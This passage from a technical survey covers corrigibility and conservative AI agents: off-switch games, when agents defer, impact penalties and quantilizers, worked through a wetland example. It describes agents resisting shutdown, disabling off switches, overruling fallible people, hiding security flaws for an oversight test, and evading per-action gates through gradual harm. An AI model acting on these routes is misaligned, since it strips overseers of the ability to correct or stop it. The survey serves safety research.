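A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The first term is then E[max{U, 0}], which is never less than the second. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better. The same reasoning made it worthwhile to wait for evidence, which here is the person's decision.

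The result holds even when the agent is very confident. At p = 0.99, the wetland agent's expected utility is 9.8 if it drains immediately and 9.9 if it defers to people who never make mistakes, because it then drains only when u1 is right.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose that people give the wrong answer with probability e, whichever candidate is right. Deferring is worth

$$10p(1 - e) - 10(1 - p)e = 10(p - e)$$

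Draining at once is worth 20p − 10, so deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p. (When p is below 0.5, the alternative is to keep the land, and the agent defers if e is below p.)

| p | Draining at once | Deferring to people who err 5 percent of the time | Highest error rate at which the agent defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 40 percent |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | 10 percent |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1 percent |

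At p = 0.99, the agent would overrule people who are right 95 percent of the time. Their refusal would divide the odds on u1 by 19, from 99 to about 5, and the agent would still think draining was right. If the designers' evidence justified only p = 0.6, the agent should have deferred, so deferring, like waiting, helps least when the prior is most overconfident. The agent would stop if two people objected and their mistakes were independent, because two refusals would divide the odds by 361, but the mistakes of neighbours who share a misconception aren't independent.

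Whether an agent asks first depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with all values equally likely, so it is 90 percent sure that the user wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible user is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the user's answer is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant books without asking. A veto is worth little here because an unwanted booking loses the user only 5 on average. The wetland agent at p = 0.9 tolerates errors of up to 10 percent because it could lose as much as it could gain. If the designers multiplied u2 by ten, it would tolerate errors of up to 9 percent even at p = 0.99.

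Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value of the action, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is uncertain and the person is responsive. In the paper's example of the opposite case, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

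Designers might respond by making the agent less certain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the agent's incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces, and that the loss grows when the agent has more actions available. They conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately. In the wetland example, this means setting p to the value the evidence supports.

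The game also assumes that getting an answer involves no delay or other loss. If an infallible answer takes one period to arrive, the earlier threshold of 0.91 for waiting applies.

Neth adds that some agents may not value learning at all. Good's theorem, which says that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives special weight to bad outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. In the wetland, for example, a maximin agent keeps the land without asking, because deferring to fallible people could score as low as −10e, while keeping the land scores 0. This keeps the marsh safe, but it also means the agent never learns whether u1 is right.

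### Mistakes in the agent's own goal

The theorem also assumes that programmers have given the agent a correct model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is.

In Carey's game, a system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. In 10 percent of systems, a programmer's sign error makes the system score the bad outcome as +54. A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and it ignores an instruction to shut down because continuing has a higher expected score. In 5 percent of games, the system is faulty and the risky action is bad. These games lower the person's average result over all games by 2.5.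 No game can be worth more than 2 to the person, so no strategy gives a positive expected result.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command.** The person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty system that can avoid the states where the button works will avoid them.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** Even a sound system then shuts down, so nobody gains anything.
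- **A reward equal to what the system would have earned by continuing.** This removes the reason to resist, but a tiny benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, brings the problem back.

These examples all use a sign error, but Carey notes that, with trivial changes to the examples, a wrong prior would cause the same problem. For example, at p = 0.9999, the wetland agent overrules people who make one mistake in a thousand answers.

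*Should Robots be Obedient?* proposed testing for a faulty model by having the robot follow orders for a trial period, then keep following them if its model predicted them badly. Carey objects that the test can miss an error in the model itself. A robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one may predict every order perfectly and then choose the bad action each time. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately, and an agent with no incentive to remove it. The worked repairs show how hard it is to design such an agent.

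### An agent that has learned everything it can

Even without a programming error, an agent may stop deferring once people have nothing left to teach it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment. An uncertain agent may accept shutdown because people know more about its goal than it does. But it might do better by refusing, learning the goal from their behaviour, and then pursuing it.

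Suppose the wetland agent is at p = 0.6 and the district wants to switch it off and decide alone. Without the agent's machines, draining would be worth only 9 if u1 is right, so shutting down is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, compared with 2 for draining at once. But suppose the agent could instead stay on, leave the land alone and watch votes until it knew which candidate was right. If waiting loses no value, that is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore resists being switched off while it is still uncertain, because it expects to find out.

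Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. Designers could try to make the agent believe that it cannot learn its goal from people's behaviour. Arbital argues that this would also remove the reason to defer, since deferring helps only if people's behaviour depends on the right goal.

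Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about deference to humans between Stuart Russell, who helped to develop the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The post illustrates the problem with an agent that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once the agent learns their favourite colour, it no longer needs them.

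Russell objects that an agent could be so sure of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better candidate zero probability. With a broad prior, the agent would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior left out the right utility function but included one that differed by 0.1 percent, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops asking once it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. It then maximises the average of the remaining candidate utility functions. He expects this average to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone can currently write down.

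Russell is right that the argument depends on a bad prior or a bad likelihood. In the wetland calculation, if both are correct, the agent's refusal gives the district 10 instead of 9 when u1 is right and leaves the marsh alone when u2 is right. But people need an off switch mainly in case the designers made a mistake. Even a list of candidate utility functions that is nearly right can lead to a very bad outcome. In the wildfowl example, the list included a candidate that would have saved the marsh, yet the votes made the agent nearly certain of u1.

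### When the agent knows things that people don't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side have private information. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version its deletion code is for. Running the code has these results, and all four cases are equally likely:

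| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other kind, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best plan the assistant sometimes acts without approval, even though the person is rational and both sides want the same thing.

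Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, some optimal plan has the assistant always defer. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to. Between these extremes, telling the person more can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. Showing the person the whole number makes a better plan possible, in which the assistant runs one kind of code without asking and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3.

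Letting the assistant send messages can also make it defer less. One extra message can change an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. But if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is again an optimal plan in which it always defers. The wetland agent should therefore give the district its flood forecast along with its proposal.

Garber and colleagues argue that it matters if the assistant acts alone, even when this gives the best average result, because the shared payoff may leave out some of what the person cares about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts their game and finds that a small set of specified utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility, meaning the agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Deference is then part of the goal and no longer depends on the agent's uncertainty.

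### Learning from a mentor

An agent can also learn which actions to take from a mentor, without estimating what those actions are worth. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues starts with a default learner, which predicts what the mentor would do, and a memory of past answers. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The default learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent finds the most similar remembered state in which the mentor chose that action.
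3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time so that the learner keeps improving.

Transferring answers between states requires an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after action a. For some constant L, every pair of states must satisfy

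$$|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))| \le L\, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

If a doctor has explained how to treat a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same treatment should be about as safe for a similar patient with a 3.1 mm spot. When the agent copies an answer from a state within distance ε of the current one, it adds at most Lε to the risk. The total added risk is at most Lε times the number of wrong predictions. With a suitable ε, this total approaches zero as the planned number of steps grows.

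A smaller ε makes each copied answer safer but requires more questions. Suppose the agent describes marshes by a single measure, scaled from 0 to 1, and sets ε to 0.1. At most ten remembered marshes with the same answer can all be more than 0.1 apart, so the agent needs about ten questions for each action, not counting random questions and those where the learner guessed wrong. With five measures, that limit rises to at least 100,000 marshes.

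If a state has n dimensions and the agent runs for T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret and the share of steps with a question both fall towards zero. The agent eventually does about as well as the mentor while seldom asking, even if some errors are permanent. But the fall is very slow when n is large. After a million steps, the formula gives a question on 3 percent of steps with one dimension and on 53 percent with ten. With ten dimensions, it would take 10^44 steps to reach 1 percent.

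The theorem also requires the mentor to follow a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and the agent to measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Kosoy's advisor

Kosoy gets a stronger result from stronger assumptions. The agent starts with equal probabilities on a finite list of N hypotheses, each with a model of the environment and a model of the advisor. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

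The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor decide.

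Suppose we adapt this to the wetland by giving each hypothesis its own utility function. Each time the agent hands over the decision, the advisor drains the marsh with probability 0.3 if u1 is right, and never drains it if u2 is right. When the agent draws u1, it favors draining, but it hands over the decision because the advisor would never drain the marsh under u2. If the advisor drains it, the agent can rule out u2. Each time the advisor keeps the land, the odds on u1 fall by 30 percent. Starting from even odds, 13 consecutive decisions to keep the land bring the probability of u1 below 1 percent.

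With discount factor γ, let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations no faster than about H^(1/4). Both bounds grow slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so a hundred times as many hypotheses makes them more than a thousand times as large. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so the agent can learn to outperform its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent approaches the mentor's performance. But unlike theirs, Kosoy's agent needs a finite number of states and must calculate a Bayesian posterior, which is usually intractable.

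The equal starting probabilities also matter. If p were 0.99 and the cutoff 2 percent, the adapted agent would discard u2 before asking anything and then drain the marsh.

In both methods, as with the pessimistic agent's mentor, a person takes the place of prior knowledge about which actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues' agent no longer depends on p, but it does depend on the choice of mentor. If the designers choose a landowner who drains marshes that the district wants to keep, the agent will learn to drain similar ones. Its regret will be low because regret is measured against what the landowner would do. Kosoy rules this out by assuming that the advisor avoids traps, which designers would have to establish in some other way.

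### Whether language-model agents ask

Agents built on language models usually have no explicit p, so researchers test directly whether they recognise when to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. Separating permission from information is useful because an agent could know every detail of a drainage plan and still have no authority to carry it out. The ten models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the proposed action without carrying it out, so an agent in the middle of a job might behave differently.

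*LPS-Bench* (2026) tests computer-use agents on longer tasks. Some of its instructions leave out critical details, and the agent should then pause and ask for explicit confirmation instead of guessing.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) studies how harmless interactions can affect later, riskier decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete a file added that morning. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note that this user prefers action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". Later, the user asks it to remove a failing step that reapplies the access policy for stored data. Without the saved note, the agent did not act unsafely in any of ten runs. In the one run the paper shows, it asked before acting and warned that access might become less restricted.

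The note records far more than the user said, since permission to delete one new file reveals little about other irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would reuse an answer only in similar situations, but its designers would need a measure of similarity that rates deleting a new file as very different from loosening access to stored data.

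## Penalising actions that close off other goals

An agent can leave room for later correction even if it never asks for guidance. Designers who don't know the right utility function can penalise the agent for changing how well it could still achieve other goals. The wetland agent might then spare the marsh even with no evidence that people value it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose this penalty in *Conservative Agency* for designers who expect to correct the agent's reward function later.

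### Measuring what an action rules out

Designers could simply penalise the agent when it can no longer return to its starting state, but that penalty would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure how much harder each state has become to reach. In a world without randomness, the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y, or 0 if there is no route. Let s be the current state and s′ the baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability is then

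$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\{R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\}$$

where |S| is the number of states. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times this average loss.

In one grid world, a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side. Both routes make the exact starting position unreachable, so an agent with the simpler penalty chose the corner. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box to the side because that left more states reachable.

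Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect under the i-th of them after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing and R for the ordinary reward, the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

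where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the auxiliary rewards are positive, the denominator cancels any change of units that they all share.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Disabling an off switch makes most goals easier to achieve, so a penalty only on losses would not discourage the agent from disabling it. Counting gains also discourages an agent from gathering options for itself while it waits.

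### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalised for. Suppose a company is about to drain the wetland whatever the agent does. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for the loss of the wetland, so it has a reason to sabotage the company's pumps. Krakovna and colleagues observed this kind of interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

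With an inaction baseline, the agent compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted, so it leaves the customer alone. But it may undo its own work. In another test, agents earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Some collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. They tested AUP in five grid worlds, with 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave each state a random number between 0 and 1. Each world checked for a different mistake, such as bumping into a person or disabling an off switch. An agent that could simulate the next nine steps avoided all five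 mistakes. It made at least one mistake when the researchers changed the baseline or penalised only losses.

An AUP agent without a simulator disabled the off switch. If it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so the penalty for disabling it immediately was only 1 before scaling. The penalty would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with actually being shut down.

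### Rewarding possible future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar rule by assuming that someone may later give the agent another task in the same place. If F(i) is the probability of future task i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to complete it from state s, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

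D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. On its own, this reward encourages the agent to take the customer's sushi, because a future task might involve it. The researchers therefore replace Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), where s′ is the inaction baseline. The agent then gains nothing by saving a task that would have become impossible anyway. Without randomness, the modified reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

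The table shows the average number of mistakes per episode. In the coin puzzle, the agent has to collect two coins without pushing boxes into places where they get stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck in corner | Boxes stuck in coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
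| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the future-task reward exactly. When a neural network estimated it instead, the agent with a baseline made 0.53 mistakes per episode in the coin puzzle.

### The other goals are a prior

Krakovna and colleagues call F a uniform prior over possible goal states. AUP's auxiliary set has the same role. Suppose the wetland agent has only u1 on its list, so draining is worth 10, and the designers add a living marsh as the one auxiliary goal. Draining lowers what the agent could achieve for the marsh from 0 to −10. If we leave out the penalty's denominator, which would be zero here, draining scores 10 − 10λ, so any λ above 1 stops it. If the auxiliary goals are about roads and machinery instead, draining changes none of them, and the agent drains the wetland no matter how large λ is.

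If the marsh is one of several auxiliary goals and has a share w of their total weight, the agent drains it when λw is below 1. An agent that averages over u1 and u2 drains it when the odds on u2, (1 − p)/p, are below 1. So λw has the same effect as those odds, and leaving the marsh out of the auxiliary goals is like giving u2 a probability of zero. But the penalty doesn't change as evidence arrives. A penalty large enough to protect the marsh from an agent that was wrongly certain of u1 would still block the drainage after a hundred votes had shown that u1 was right.

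With relative reachability, the prior depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If the states are a hundred land-use plans and fifty include a living marsh, draining the marsh makes half of them unreachable, and the penalty is 0.5. If the agent's model instead has one state for the marsh and 99 for different crops, the penalty is 0.01. To stop the draining, β must be above 20 in the first case and above 1,000 in the second.

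The choice of what to measure can also make the penalty harmful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the total mass of waste. The system might choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. They conclude that designers still have to specify which effects are bad, even though the penalty was meant to spare them that work.

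### When random goals are enough

In the crate-pushing test, Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect, though none was designed to protect anything. They suggest that an agent's ability to achieve many different goals rises and falls together. Spilling paint in a factory, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

Penalising lost value under random goals may not protect the wetland. Suppose the agent could settle permanently on any of the hundred land-use plans, and each random goal gives every plan an independent, uniformly random value between 0 and 1. The best of the hundred plans is worth 100/101 on average, or 0.990. Draining leaves fifty plans, and the best of those is worth 50/51 on average, or 0.980, a loss of only about 1 percent. If draining earned a reward of 1, λ would have to be about 100 to stop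 it. Adding more random goals wouldn't help, because the average loss would still be about 1 percent. Random goals are better at protecting things that are useful for many purposes, such as a clean floor, than things that matter for one purpose.

Larger experiments used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game as a test for side effects and described relative reachability and AUP as needing more research before they could handle large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then adapted AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and they measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps.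 A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.

The AUP agent caused 28, 39, 63 and about 75 percent as much disturbance in the four tasks as an agent without the penalty. It earned less reward in one task but 11 percent more in the task where new cells appeared at random. An auxiliary reward made from a random combination of pixels prevented much less damage in three of the four tasks, so some structure in the goal seems to help. The researchers were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. They suspected that the best achievable values of different goals are strongly correlated, which might explain why one was enough, but they had no full explanation.

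AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly, whatever auxiliary goals the designers choose. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the best achievable value of any reward function between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the difference is at most 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step and at most 10 for a permanent change. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a large penalty for a permanent change. Draining the marsh is permanent, but it incurs no penalty if no auxiliary goal depends on the marsh.

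### Useful changes and bad defaults

A penalty on irreversible change can also block changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues reply that a strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, but a penalty allows it if the reward is large enough. A penalty can also lead the agent to compromise. If the wetland agent has the option of draining only the upper meadow, which scores 7 under u1 and −3 under u2, it will do so for any λ between 0.43 and 2.33.

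This reply depends on choosing a suitable λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent becomes effective. In SafeLife, agents with a high λ stopped moving. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down in λ can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does harm. If the wetland agent can only drain the whole marsh or keep all of it, its designers would learn that λ is low enough only after the agent had drained the marsh.

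Recent tests with language-model agents suggest that blocking useful actions is a real problem. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks an agent's actions against a handwritten list of which actions can undo which. The gate gives each action a reversibility score from 0 to 1 and blocks any below 0.80. On simulated airline customer service, it raised the average task scores of four of six models by between 0.11 and 0.18. But it lowered the scores of the two strongest models there, and on retail tasks it cut the score of one of them, gpt-oss-120B, from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure only completed tasks, so they don't show whether the gate prevented harm.

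Agreeing on what is reversible can also be hard. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) graded 536 software tools on a five-level scale. Sufi then rated 148 of them with help from an AI system, and only 75 ratings matched the original grades. One difficulty is that deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it.

Another objection is that doing nothing may itself be harmful. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing, so spilling coffee on the seats does no damage relative to that baseline. Similarly, if the wetland agent operates the sluice that keeps the marsh wet, the marsh dries out in a baseline where the agent does nothing from now on, so draining it incurs no penalty.

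Krakovna and colleagues answer that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what is safe, and that the agent doesn't cause the default outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that researchers who study side effects use the baseline to measure the agent's impact, not to judge its performance. This describes the method fairly, but the method still doesn't protect a marsh that depends on the agent. Designers could use a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, though Lindner and colleagues consider this slow and not always feasible.

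A penalty for all change also discourages improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that averages only the negative changes across several value functions, so improvements are not penalised. The drawback is that this does not discourage the agent from escaping its off switch, since escaping shutdown looks like an improvement. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a large penalty could instead prompt the agent to ask its designers. This would suit the wetland example, because a single auxiliary goal that depends on the marsh could make the agent ask even at p = 0.99.

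### Many small steps

An agent might avoid a large penalty by doing harm gradually. Suppose it drains the marsh with a hundred small ditches, each of which adds 0.1 to farm output and takes 0.1 from what the agent could still achieve for the marsh. Without the denominator, the penalties add up to the same total as for one large step, so a λ above 1 stops the first ditch. Gradual harm does escape the penalty if the agent's model rounds such small changes to zero, and it also gets past a gate that judges each action separately. POLAR scores a series of actions by its least reversible step, so a hundred steps that each score 0.9 would all pass.

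The stepwise baseline creates a different problem when harm is delayed. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open a door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A simulator that predicts the broken vase doesn't solve the problem, because the agent incurs the whole penalty when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door. An inaction baseline that starts from the beginning gives it a reason, but also brings back the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prefer that baseline and would use the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing its work, for example by rewarding every moment that the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to resist shutdown to keep collecting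 the reward.

### Scores from overseers

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five goals and puts a version of AUP above the ordinary task. Its proofs require only that the auxiliary goals be diverse, and a diverse set could still contain no goal that involves marshes.

With language models, designers can ask for judgements instead of calculating how well the agent could achieve each goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace each Qᵢ with a score from an overseer, which can be a smaller model. They penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. They also adjust λ after each step:

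$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓₜ is the loss at step t, α is the loss rate the designers accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The long-run loss rate stays at or below α if the default action is always safe and the overseers' scores always distinguish it from other actions.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems, and the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in about half of the most thorough ones. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each fix. With a target of 5 percent, the method chose a flawed fix 5.0 percent of the time and solved 14.3 percent of the problems. Always choosing the most thorough fix led to a flawed choice 55.0 percent of the time and solved 29.0 percent of the problems, while always choosing the default led to no flawed choices and solved 12.0 percent. In a text adventure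 game with a target of 15 percent, the method lowered ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent and earned about the same reward.

Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. In the game, λ started at 0, so a wetland agent with the same settings would drain the marsh before any loss raised λ. A high starting value would only delay this. Suppose draining is worth 10 and changes the overseers' scores by 10, so the agent drains the marsh once λ falls below 1. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, λ falls by 0.005 after each harmless step. An agent that starts at λ = 2 will therefore drain the marsh after about 200 harmless steps.

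## Staying close to a trusted policy

A penalty on change protects the marsh only if its loss affects an auxiliary goal or an overseer notices it. Designers can instead choose a base policy, a pattern of behaviour they trust, and limit how far the agent may depart from it. The base policy is also a prior, but over actions instead of utility functions. Suppose the designers trust the district's experienced land managers, who drain one in a thousand marshes like this one.

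### Sampling from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an agent called a quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of the base policy's actions, instead of taking the best action it can find. It ranks the actions by expected utility and works down from the top until the base policy's total probability of taking them reaches q. It then chooses among these actions in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. With q = 1 it copies the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it approaches an agent that takes the best action the base policy could take.

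Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. Actions wholly inside the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action on the boundary gets less than that, and everything below gets 0. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. For any measure of harm c(a) that is never negative,

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\, c(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q} E_D[c]$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy. With q = 0.1, the wetland agent drains with a probability of at most 1 percent. It reaches that limit at p = 0.99, because draining ranks first, whereas an agent that follows Dewey's formula drains for certain. The probability is still 1 percent at p = 1, where u2 is missing from the list.

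The designers don't have to specify the harm, because the bound holds for every c. No other rule that satisfies the bound for every c has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. When c is zero except at one action, the bound limits the agent to taking that action at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does. Under this limit, the agent maximizes expected utility by taking the highest-ranked actions as often as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

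### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound gives less protection the more often the base policy drains. If the managers drained one marsh in ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could drain every time. Like a penalty on change, the bound also keeps restricting draining after votes have shown that draining is right, unless the designers use a base policy that responds to votes as the managers would.

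MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises other weaknesses that Taylor found. Ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. To see the problem with repetition, suppose draining the wetland takes three steps, and the base policy takes each one independently with a probability of 0.1, so it completes all three once in a thousand cases. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans at q = 0.1 completes them at most once in a hundred. But if it applies q = 0.1 to each step separately, and each step ranks first, it always drains the wetland.

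When utilities are extreme, a base policy's great harms and great benefits may cancel out, and a quantilizer that keeps the harms but gives up the benefits can do much worse than the base policy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formalizes this by splitting the true reward into the part the designers wrote down and a missing part. If the missing part is never positive and averages at least −k under the base policy, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected written reward minus k/q. If the designers wrote u1 but u2 is right, the missing part for draining is −20, so k is 0.02. At q = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is exactly what the agent gets by draining once in a hundred cases. If the missing part can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base policy has any guarantee.

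Carey also tested quantilizers on a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed written reward. In all three, the quantilizers beat an agent that maximised the written reward. Compared with simply imitating the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and on pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The agents learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

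A version for faulty reward signals is less suitable for a wetland. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with high observed rewards and stays there. This limits the damage if few of the states give false rewards, but the agent would have to drain the marsh to observe the reward for drained land.

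Another objection is that designers will be tempted to lower q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that doing so seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI partly answers this second concern by arguing that building a maximiser may be a good way to get high utility but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base policy builds a maximiser once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000.

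### Measuring distance from the base policy

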